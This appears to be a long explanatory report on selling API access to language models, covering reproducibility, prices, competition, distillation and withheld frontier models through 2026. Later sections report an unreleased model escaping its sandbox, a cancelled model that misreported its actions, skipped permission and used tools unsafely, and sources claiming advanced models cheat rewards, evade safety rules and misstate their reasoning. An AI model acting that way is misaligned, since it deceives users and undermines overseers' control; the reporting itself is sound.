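| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | December 11, 2026 (planned) | 170 | 0 |

Half of the papers that named GPT-3 came out after OpenAI had retired it, so nobody could rerun their experiments when they appeared. The researchers had probably finished the experiments while the model was still available, but review and publication took too long.

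Hosted models can disappear within three months. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports tests on fifteen models between May 30 and June 11, 2026. On August 17, ten of them were no longer available from the same service. Other researchers could still use the saved outputs to look for mistakes in the analysis, but they could not send new prompts to those ten models.

Model retirement is only one obstacle to repeating research, and others often come first. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers from two 2024 conferences. Eighteen used OpenAI's models and seemed to provide everything needed for a repeat, but 13 of these turned out to have incomplete code or data. The team ran the other five several times and checked whether the published scores fell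 within the range of its own results. It partly reproduced two studies and failed to reproduce the other three.

Keeping old models available would not have fixed the thirteen incomplete studies. Journals could probably do more good at less cost by checking that authors share working code and saved outputs. Wolfrath and colleagues also want authors to report the exact version of a model, as medical researchers report the lot number of a drug. That would remove some confusion, but a version number doesn't let researchers run a model that its developer has withdrawn.

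Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using open-weight models, and archiving the weights with the paper, for work that others must be able to repeat years later. In 2021, this would have meant using much less capable models. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models are now only about four months behind, so researchers give up much less. They still have to pay for computers that can run the model, or hire a hosting company and check that it is running the right model.

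## What paid access changed for competition: prices, entry and market data

An API creates one market in which labs sell the use of their models to software developers, and another in which those developers compete to sell products built on the models. Before 2020, a company that wanted to build on a frontier language model usually had to train it, but afterwards it could pay to use one by the token. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, cite an estimate that businesses' spending on API access grew from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025.

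Other companies work between the labs and the developers. Inference providers run models on their own computers and charge for their use, and marketplaces such as OpenRouter pass requests to many providers. A company can also compete in several ways at once. Google, for example, trains models, hosts other labs' models, and sells finished products to the public.

### Who entered after GPT-3

AI21 Labs began in 2017 and Cohere in 2019, both before the GPT-3 API, but they adopted OpenAI's business of selling access to a general-purpose text model through an API, with similar usage rules. In August 2021, 14 months after OpenAI's launch, AI21 Labs began selling access to a model with 178 billion weights, slightly more than GPT-3. It had some help from NVIDIA, which had published software for splitting a large training run across many processors.

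Developers who wanted to download a model of GPT-3's size waited longer. EleutherAI's largest model still had 20 billion weights when Meta released OPT-175B to approved researchers in May 2022. Meta had built it in 78 days, including 33 days of training, and then took about four months to publish it. BigScience trained BLOOM with €3 million worth of computing from French public agencies. A well-funded lab could therefore copy GPT-3 fairly quickly once it decided to. The delay came mostly from a shortage of groups with the money, the engineers and a reason to give the result away.

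In September 2020, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products and services. Microsoft described the licence as exclusive, and OpenAI said the deal would not affect API customers. The licence let Microsoft build the technology itself into its software, whereas other companies could only pay for GPT-3's output through the API. Microsoft later sold OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud too, but Demirer and colleagues found that Azure charged the same as OpenAI for the same model.

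Open-weight models led to a different kind of entry, because anyone with enough processors can host one. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of inference providers on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. Fourteen open models each had at least ten companies hosting them. The number of developers whose models were on sale also grew during 2025, from 43 to 85, but the number selling closed models stayed at ten from April onward. By this count, selling access to somebody else's model had become much easier than entering the market with a closed one.

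Many companies host open-weight models, but most requests go to a few models. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) ranks the open-weight models that customers of hosting services used most. DeepSeek-V3/R1 received 32% of requests to the ranked models, and the top five together received 87%. These shares exclude requests to less popular models, so they somewhat overstate the concentration.

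### What happened to prices

OpenAI made its first large price cuts before Google and Anthropic had opened their APIs. In September 2022 it cut Davinci's price from $60 to $20 per million tokens. In March 2023 it began selling GPT-3.5 Turbo, a better model, for $2, and credited the lower price to improvements in how it ran the model. Cohere and AI21 Labs were already competing for developers, but pressure from the largest rivals cannot fully explain this thirtyfold fall.

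The cost of a small job shows how far prices have moved since. Summarizing a 1,000-word article in 100 words cost almost 9 cents with Davinci at its original price. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, at the prices Coakley and colleagues listed, the same 1,333 input tokens and 133 output tokens cost:

Gemini 2.5 Flash: (1,333 × $0.30 + 133 × $2.50) ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.07 cents

Gemini 2.5 Flash is about 120 times cheaper than GPT-3 for this task, though it would cost more if it wrote hidden reasoning before the summary, since providers charge for those tokens too. It is also far more capable than GPT-3, so the price of GPT-3-level performance fell even further. The investor Guido Appenzeller estimated in 2024 that a small Llama model matched GPT-3's score on a standard knowledge test for 6 cents per million tokens, a thousandth of Davinci's original price.

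Economists have since measured how far prices fell for better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of the cheapest model in GPT-4's class fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates how the typical price on OpenRouter changed, adjusting for capability, speed and other features.

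| What the estimate follows | Times cheaper each year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The cheapest model in GPT-4's class | About 32 | Demirer and colleagues |
| The cost of reaching a fixed test score | 5 to 10 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| The typical price, adjusted for quality | About 3.4 | Zhang and colleagues |

The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. A customer who always moves to the cheapest adequate model saves the most. Zhang and colleagues give more weight to popular models, which are often not the cheapest. They also adjust for whether a model has open weights, so they don't count a customer's saving from switching to an open model as a fall in price.

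### Cheaper computing, better methods and rivals

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes. They looked at open-weight models alone, because many companies can host the same one and competition should keep its price near the cost of running it. They then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. What remained, about a threefold improvement each year, they attributed to better methods, such as training a smaller model to do the work of a larger one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the contribution of hardware at about 1.3 times a year. It also gives a wide range for better methods on one science test, from 1.5 to 6.8 times. Using the central figures:

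yearly fall in price = hardware (1.3) × methods (3) × everything else

Improvements in hardware and methods together cut the cost of a fixed level of performance by a factor of about 3.9 each year. Prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, so everything else would have to contribute a factor of about 1.3 to 2.6. Part of this probably comes from competition squeezing profit margins, and part from any difference in how fast the methods behind closed and open models improve. Technical progress therefore seems to explain most of the fall, and competition's share is very uncertain.

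Competition also saves customers money when they switch to a better or cheaper new model, even if sellers don't cut the prices of existing ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the sellers of paid models changed a model's list price in only 3.5% of weeks. Weighted by use, the prices of models already on sale rose by about 11% a year, mainly because introductory discounts on two popular models ended. When DeepSeek released two models in the winter of 2024–2025 at about a tenth of its rivals' prices, those rivals barely changed their posted prices.

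Many customers have spent the savings on better models, so the average price paid per token on OpenRouter fell by only 17% a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the newest frontier models on the same kind of test rose 3- to 18-fold each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. A startup that must always offer the best model may therefore face rising bills, even though it could now buy GPT-4's abilities for almost nothing.

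### How readily customers switch

OpenRouter is the main source of evidence on switching between models because it publishes how much customers use each one. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's language model use. Its customers are unusually likely to be programmers and startups, and people who want to switch have a particular reason to sign up, because a developer using OpenRouter can change models by editing one line of code. Studies of OpenRouter therefore probably overstate how readily customers switch in the market as a whole.

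In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) collected daily OpenRouter usage figures for 249 models from January to April 2025 and examined how usage changed around three releases. Developers adopted each new model within weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped sharply, but use of OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models didn't visibly change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gained many users without an obvious loss for any rival. The method can't rule out coincidences, such as a large app joining OpenRouter in the same week. Still, the results suggest that customers saw the models as products with different strengths.

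How commonly customers use several suppliers depends heavily on which customers a study counts. In Borri and colleagues' account-level records from January 2024 to April 2026, the average account used more than five models, and 70% of accounts used at least two providers. Demirer and colleagues found much less variety among businesses on Azure, where more than half used a single model in any given month and most of the others sent over 90% of their text to one model.

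The difference between the OpenRouter and Azure figures has at least two causes besides the type of customer. An account that changes supplier once in two years counts as using two providers in the OpenRouter records, but a monthly count would show it using one in almost every month. Azure also mostly offered OpenAI's models during the study, so its customers had fewer alternatives. The share of businesses using several models rose from about a quarter to a half in two years, but Demirer and colleagues think most of them were experimenting.

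Price matters most when everything else is the same. Demirer and colleagues compared companies hosting the same open-weight model on the same day. When a host's price was 1% lower, its customers used about 1.11% more tokens:

elasticity = percentage change in use ÷ percentage change in price ≈ −1.11

At that rate, a host that cut its price by 10% would sell about 12% more and earn about 1% more revenue. OpenRouter often chooses the host automatically and favors cheap ones, so its software accounts for part of the increase in sales.

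*State of AI* (2026), a report based on 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter use, found a far weaker relationship. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But this compares different models without adjusting for quality. Expensive models tend to be better, which hides some of the effect of price, so the figure is a poor guide to what would happen if one lab cut its prices.

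### Leaders that last a few months

Market shares on OpenRouter changed quickly in 2025. Anthropic handled about 50% of tokens early in the year, by Demirer and colleagues' count. Google then rose to just above 40%, and DeepSeek peaked at 20%. In late August, xAI took a large share from Google and Anthropic with a cheap coding model. The ten most popular models in December handled about 60% of the traffic, and none had existed in February.

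Zhang and colleagues tracked revenue instead of tokens, using weekly records from February 2024 to October 2026. They linked each version's sales to its price and its scores on independent tests. A frontier version's share of revenue halved within 12 weeks of its first month on sale, and after a year it was about 4% of its starting level. But spending on OpenRouter was growing so fast that the median version still on sale after a year earned only about 8% less than at the start.

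Zhang and colleagues followed 62 frontier versions for up to a year and found that newer versions from rival labs took about four fifths of the share those versions lost, or about two thirds under another definition of a frontier version. This seems to conflict with Fradkin's finding that Claude users mostly moved to the next Claude, but Fradkin studied only three launches over a few weeks. In Zhang and colleagues' data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of paid revenue in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its own successor's release. They describe the path of OpenAI's GPT-4o as more common: it rose to 18% of revenue, fell in steps as rivals released new models, and had less than 1% a year after its launch.

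How quickly a frontier version lost share depended on the task. Its share halved in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but did not fall in translation. Better models evidently matter less for translation than for programming. Developers stopped serving old versions after a median of 16 months, which was a reasonable business decision because few customers on OpenRouter still paid for them by then.

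### Open models' share of use and of money

For most of 2025, customers preferred closed models to cheaper open-weight ones. MIT Sloan reports a study by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue in which closed models handled nearly 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, although open models cost 87% less and reached about 90% of closed models' performance at release. Customers may have valued reliability or abilities that tests don't measure, or they may not have wanted the trouble of switching.

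Some customers switch providers when the saving is large. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) gives the example of Lindy, a startup that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

Demirer and colleagues report that open models' share of tokens fell from 45% in August 2025 to 25% in December. It then rose steeply, to 69.1% in a later snapshot given in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* by the investor Tunguz. The two counts may classify some models differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large change.

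A share of tokens says little about who earns the money. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* cites average prices from mid-2025 of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. If those prices still applied, open models' share of spending would be:

(69.1 × $0.23) ÷ (69.1 × $0.23 + 30.9 × $1.86) ≈ 22%

Closed models would still earn more than three quarters of the revenue while processing less than a third of the text. Most of the open models' revenue would go to the companies hosting them, and often not to the labs that paid for the training.

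### How far open models trail

A lab can charge more for a closed model if customers can't download one that is just as good. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by four months, based on an index that combines many tests. On this index, the best open-weight model has been an average of eight points behind the best closed one since January 2026. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag in months doesn't neatly match the gap in points because one strong release can open a gap of several points immediately.

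Another 2026 analysis finds a longer lag on benchmarks that keep their questions private. It used 17 benchmarks and measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing the same. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 matched them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. In 2026, the lag was about four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, close to Epoch's figure, and eight to ten months on those with private questions.

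The most likely explanation is that some developers of open models train on public test questions or very similar tasks, which raises the models' scores more than their usefulness. But the private figure could also be too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often send them to an independent host instead of DeepSeek's or Moonshot's own API. Audits have found that some hosts run models badly, which makes the models look weaker than they are.

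Both groups of benchmarks show that open models' lag behind closed models has grown since January 2025. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* They divide language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. Open models took eight and a half months to match o1-preview, which began the era of reasoning models. In the current era of agents, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in under five months.

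Both findings can be true, because the closed labs keep releasing models while the open ones catch up. Kimi K2.6 came out on April 20, 2026, four days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. The time open models take to match the first model of an era shows how long a breakthrough stays exclusive, but a customer choosing a supplier today cares more about how far they trail the latest closed model.

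Tests also don't measure everything customers pay for. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, but they still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic had built around it. The longer estimate of the lag is probably more relevant to pricing because it depends less on questions developers could prepare for. By either estimate, a closed lab has little time to earn back the cost of a model.

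### Learning from a rival's answers

Selling access makes it easier for a rival to catch up, because anyone with an account can collect a model's answers and train another model on them. Researchers call this distillation. A lab can distill its own models to make cheaper versions, and a competitor can distill them without permission.

In March 2023, a team at Stanford paid OpenAI less than $500 for 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, then spent less than $100 on computing to train a small version of Meta's LLaMA on them. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions much as OpenAI's model did. But *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, a paper from a group at Berkeley, soon reported limits to the method. Models trained this way copied ChatGPT's confident style well enough to impress human raters, but they gained little in factual knowledge or in skills the examples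 didn't cover, so a rival still needs a strong model of its own to start from.

Labs have responded with contracts and technical limits. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic has a similar rule. When it released o1-preview, OpenAI also began hiding its models' full reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the figures are right, the rule is hard to enforce against anyone willing to open accounts under false names.

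Distillation probably shortens the lag between closed and open models, but nobody outside the labs can say by how much. DeepSeek and Moonshot also publish original methods, and a lab can learn a lot from a rival's papers without using its API. A lab can reasonably refuse to help train its own replacement, but the ban also limits competition by stopping honest customers from using the outputs they paid for to build rival models.

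### When the supplier sells the same product

Companies that build on a lab's API also face the risk that the lab may start selling a competing product. Jasper used GPT-3 to write marketing copy for businesses. Investors valued it at $1.5 billion in October 2022, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could do much of the same work for free. By July 2023 Jasper was laying off staff. Jasper also competed with other copywriting tools, so ChatGPT may not have been the only cause.

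Anthropic also competed with coding tools that used its models. In April 2025, Fradkin found that Claude was the most used model in both Cline and Roo Code, two popular coding apps on OpenRouter. The next month, Anthropic made its own coding tool, Claude Code, generally available. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has since added more than $65 billion in annualized revenue, but they don't say how much came from Claude Code.

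A lab that sells model access to companies it also competes with has an advantage over them, even if it treats them all alike. Suppose a builder charges $20 a month and pays the lab $12 for tokens that cost the lab $6 to produce. The lab could offer the same product for $11 and still make money, while the builder would lose money at that price even before paying its staff. Competition lawyers have long called this a margin squeeze.

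The supplier can also refuse to sell. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the direct access to Claude that Windsurf, another coding tool, had been using. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf at the time, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf could still look for capacity from other companies that hosted Claude, but those companies also needed Anthropic's permission to offer it.

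Builders can protect themselves by supporting several models. Cline and Roo Code already offered Gemini and DeepSeek alongside Claude. This works well when another model is nearly as good for the task and customers don't insist on a particular one. The spread of open-weight models helps more than the number of closed labs, because no supplier can withdraw a model that many companies host.

### Did APIs widen competition or concentrate it?

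The strongest evidence that APIs widened competition is that many companies with no AI researchers began selling products built on frontier models. Startups such as Cohere and Anthropic could also earn money from a model without first building a search engine or an office suite to put it in. Customers got much cheaper models and a choice of suppliers, and no lab stayed in first place on OpenRouter for long.

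The argument that the AI market is concentrated starts with the labs' need for computing power and data. In April 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority described more than 90 partnerships and investments linking AI developers to Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA. It worried that firms controlling computing power and data could restrict rivals' access, and that large firms could use their hold on existing markets to steer customers toward their own AI.

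In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Some of the agreements required the labs to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it costly for labs to change cloud companies and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about the labs' technology. Neither the FTC staff nor the UK authority had shown that customers were paying more as a result. In March 2025, the UK authority decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had not become control. It added that this decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

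Usage data show that a few firms had most of the business at any moment, even though the leader kept changing. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. Four equal firms would score 4 × 25² = 2,500, and US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Demirer and colleagues found scores between 3,000 and 5,000 for several uses on OpenRouter, including programming, and nearly 8,000 for translation, though they caution that a category of use isn't necessarily a market in the legal sense. Zhang and colleagues found that ten model versions took 88% of paid revenue in the median week.

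Whether selling API access widened or limited competition depends on the alternative. It clearly widened competition compared with announcing models without access, since builders couldn't have used those models at all. Publishing the weights would probably have allowed more competition than selling access did. Demirer and colleagues found that the hosts of an open model charge very different prices for it and change them often. Nearly all sellers of a closed model charge the same price, because its developer decides who may sell it.

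Publishing GPT-3's weights might have left OpenAI with too little revenue to train a successor. But even at the high prices of 2020, API revenue paid for only part of OpenAI's research, and Microsoft's investment paid for much of the rest.

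## Models withheld by labs that sell access

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to some of their models and withhold others. Since 2022 they have delayed releases for months, limited models to selected customers, cancelled a launch and published results from models that outsiders cannot use. Unlike in the years of Gopher and PaLM, a lab that withholds a model now usually sells a weaker one to anyone who wants it.

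### Delays since GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the safety report it published with the model, and released it on March 14, 2023. It spent much of the time between testing the model and training it to refuse dangerous requests. GPT-4 was already about three months old when OpenAI launched ChatGPT with an older model in November 2022. Before it had an API, OpenAI had also held back the GPT-3 paper for months.

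| Model | Starting point | First public access | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Training finished in August 2022 | March 14, 2023 | About 7 months |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Announced on December 20, 2024 | April 16, 2025 | Almost 4 months |
| First version of Mythos (Anthropic) | Staff began using it on February 24, 2026 | None by late June 2026 | At least 4 months |

These gaps aren't directly comparable because they start from different events. Labs seldom publish the date training ended, and they often keep adjusting a model until its release.

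The dates for o3 come from Epoch AI's file of benchmark scores, which lists a release date and a publication date for each version. The two dates are the same for most recent API models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, so labs now rarely announce a commercial model long before they sell it. The wait may have moved to the period before the announcement, when outsiders don't know about the model.

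### Mythos and Gemini 4 Carbon

Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing whether Mythos might damage the company's own systems, then let its staff use the model widely. Six weeks later, on April 7, 2026, it announced Project Glasswing, a preview for a group of invited companies. Anthropic had warned that Mythos was very good at finding software flaws, which criminals could use to break into computer networks. If the companies that run important systems had the model first, they could repair some of those flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

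Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its formal rules for handling dangerous models, did not require it to withhold Mythos. The company's leaders therefore made the decision at their own discretion, and they may have had more than one reason. *Release tension* (2026) describes exclusivity as a powerful marketing tool. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank on the first list of invited companies, and within days the board of an Asian lender had called in its chief executive to explain how the lender could join.

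The envy over access to Mythos is weak evidence that Anthropic restricted the model for publicity. A company that only wanted to create demand would probably have started selling to everyone while interest was high. Anthropic had still not put Mythos on general sale by late June, though on June 9 it had begun selling Fable 5, which it presented as a safer version.

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. But a model that poses no such risk could still help criminals shut down hundreds of hospitals. The post's stronger argument is that when only selected partners can use a model, most people cannot see what the best AI systems can do, so they have less chance to prepare for them.

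The head start for defenders is also limited. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's index. If the lag is similar for finding software flaws, withholding a model for much longer than that may not keep the ability from attackers.

Google limited Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users in October 2026. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) that the model had taken first place on its index, nine points above Google's previous model. The company had given it the same tests as rival models, which nobody outside Google could do with PaLM in 2022. A restricted release can therefore give the public better evidence than an announcement alone, provided that the selected users include independent testers who are allowed to publish their findings.

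### The US government's limits in June 2026

In early June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order creating a framework for the government to spend up to 30 days examining the national security risks of the most advanced models before their release. O'Brien (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the order called participation voluntary and that officials were still developing the framework.

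The government soon went further with a Commerce Department order on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by taking both models offline for everyone, probably because a company that sells access online has no quick way to check every user's nationality.

On June 26, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and companies that run infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed offline for several more days. The more powerful model, Mythos 5, returned first because officials could examine a short list of organizations much more easily than the general public.

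On the same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and limited access to about 20 unnamed customers whom the administration had approved. OpenAI said the model was better at finding and repairing security flaws than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross the company's own risk threshold. The company expected to offer broader access within weeks and did not want this kind of government approval to become "the long-term default."

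OpenAI also gave its own reasons for releasing Sol gradually. It said the model was a large step up in ability and had uncertain risks, especially in combination with other tools. It is therefore hard to say how widely OpenAI would have released Sol if the administration had not intervened. The company objected to the approval process but did not claim that it would otherwise have opened the model to everyone that day.

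Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford and an executive at an AI security company, said that almost nobody in his field saw a factual basis for the action against Fable. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on the model and found that it posed no risks beyond those of other publicly available models, including Chinese ones. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for alarming officials in April by describing Mythos as a cyber weapon, though he conceded "there was some truth to it." Stamos's criticism deserves more weight because he was judging the evidence on Fable itself, while Sacks was defending the administration.

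Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected that officials were deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Four months later, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) described the result as a licensing system in practice.

Both labs kept their models on their own servers, so the government could act quickly by regulating only the labs, as Shevlane had expected with structured access. But this also means customers can lose a hosted model within hours, whether or not the government has good reasons.

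### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had begun to slow its own work in the summer. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment where researchers test a model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a security incident involving Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety rules.

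On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and its coding product in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its immediate predecessor at telling users honestly which actions it had taken and at asking for permission before going ahead with tasks. She said it also sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

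Both faults matter more in a model that acts for its user than in one that only answers questions. If a model sends an email when the user asked only for a draft, and then denies sending it, the user may not discover the mistake until someone replies. TheWrap's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that Jain told reporters the model "didn't quite meet the bar."

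OpenAI's decision to withhold the model is among the better evidence that safety concerns can stop a release. Jain gave specific reasons on the record, and the company gained little from admitting that its new model deceived people more than the old one when it could have blamed a technical delay. But OpenAI withheld only that version. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited about a month longer than planned for a new model.

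### Results from models the public cannot use

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The competition's graders marked Google's answers. OpenAI hired three former medallists to mark its model's proofs, which it published. OpenAI said it did not plan to release a model this good at mathematics for several months. Google gave its gold-medal version to a small group of mathematicians and sold subscribers a faster version that scored lower on the same problems.

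These announcements resemble DeepMind's announcement of AlphaZero, but a reader can confirm that an Olympiad proof is correct by following every step, regardless of who or what wrote it. Readers could not confirm AlphaZero's match score in the same way from its published games.

Computers did a large part of the checking for the much harder results of 2026. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author writes the theorem and its proof so precisely that a small program can test whether each step follows from the ones before. Readers still need to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one they care about and that the author has added no extra assumptions. They don't need to have access to the model that found the proof or to trust the lab that trained it.

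OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on October 18, 2026. The company had a Lean version of the proof the next day and published both on October 26, according to its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). On December 4, it published six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) reports that the main result also has a Lean proof.

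Anthropic's discovery about cryptography was easy to check for another reason. Some widely used security standards depend on "seed" numbers that the US National Security Agency supplied without explaining where they came from, and some people suspected a hidden weakness. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Anyone can rerun such a generator and compare the numbers. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a reward for the answer, did this and got the same seeds.

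Anthropic also said that the model had needed less than half an hour. Valsorda's check could not confirm this, because it tested the answer and not the search. The same limit applies to the proofs. Outsiders cannot see how many problems a model tried, how much computing it used or how much help it had from people. Its success rate is:

success rate = problems solved ÷ problems attempted

A lab that publishes 300 proofs has told readers how many problems its model solved, but not how many it attempted. The model's success rate would be 75% if it attempted 400 problems and 1% if it attempted 30,000. Either rate would be remarkable for famous open problems, but the difference would matter a lot to a mathematician deciding whether to pay for the model. The average cost of a solution also depends on the number of failures, since the lab pays for the computing they use.

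The role of human researchers is just as hard to determine. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. The proof doesn't show how many of the ideas came from the mathematician, or whether someone without the same training could have obtained it from the model.

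### The employees who think their models are too dangerous

Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm*, an Axios article published on November 24, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen unnamed sources "familiar with the internal debates" said that both companies had models far more powerful than those on sale, and that staff had found these models difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests.

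The sources described two technical problems. Labs train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models find more ways to earn the reward by cheating, including by getting around safety rules. Researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but according to the sources, the most advanced models write less of it and sometimes give a misleading account of what they are doing.

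Some employees thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. Employees were also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. The companies could then sell science or business products that used such a model without giving customers the model itself.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson, as Mills quotes them, disputed that the companies have much stronger unreleased models.

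The article draws on enough sources to be good evidence of a serious debate at both companies. Public statements also support this. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead, who works on making models follow human intentions, wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe." OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and the escape of its model during the summer also fit what the sources said about control.

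The article is much weaker evidence of how many employees hold these views. Alarmed people have more reason to talk to a reporter than satisfied people, and two dozen sources are a small fraction of the staff at two large companies. "Familiar with the internal debates" could also describe someone who heard about a test from a colleague but never saw the results. Readers cannot tell which sources had worked with the strongest models, or whether several were repeating the same story.

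Unnamed sources also cannot establish how capable or dangerous a particular model is. The published proofs confirm that unreleased models are extremely good at mathematics, but they do not show that people would be unable to control them. In a discussion of the Effective Altruism Forum post *speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, one contributor suggested that a whistleblower would need to bring proof, such as a model's outputs, records of its work or extensive internal correspondence. Independent testers with access to the models could provide better evidence, because they could choose the tests.

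### Patel's case that labs will release less

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, expects the gap between public and internal models to grow. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he argues that labs will soon gain less by selling their best models and more by using them for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

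To release a model, a lab has to build filters against misuse, prepare the service with its cloud partners, deal with legal questions and train the model for tasks, such as designing slides, that its own researchers don't need. This work takes staff away from building the next model. Patel also expects releases to become unpopular once each new model threatens another group of office workers. A lab might then avoid a public backlash by keeping its progress to itself.

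Faster progress would make any delay more costly to the public, even if the delay stayed the same length:

gap in ability = rate of progress × length of delay

GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored 158 the following April, a rise of about one point a month. At that rate, a four-month delay in release would leave the public about four points behind, or about eight if the rate doubled.

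Revenue from customers gives labs a reason to keep releasing models, but Patel thinks it will matter less. A lab that believes it can be the first to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would expect to earn much more from that than from selling today's models. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes a passage from the essay with figures from a leaked letter by the investment firm Situational Awareness. The firm estimates that Anthropic's own staff and systems account for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026, and that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments or its own use of Claude.

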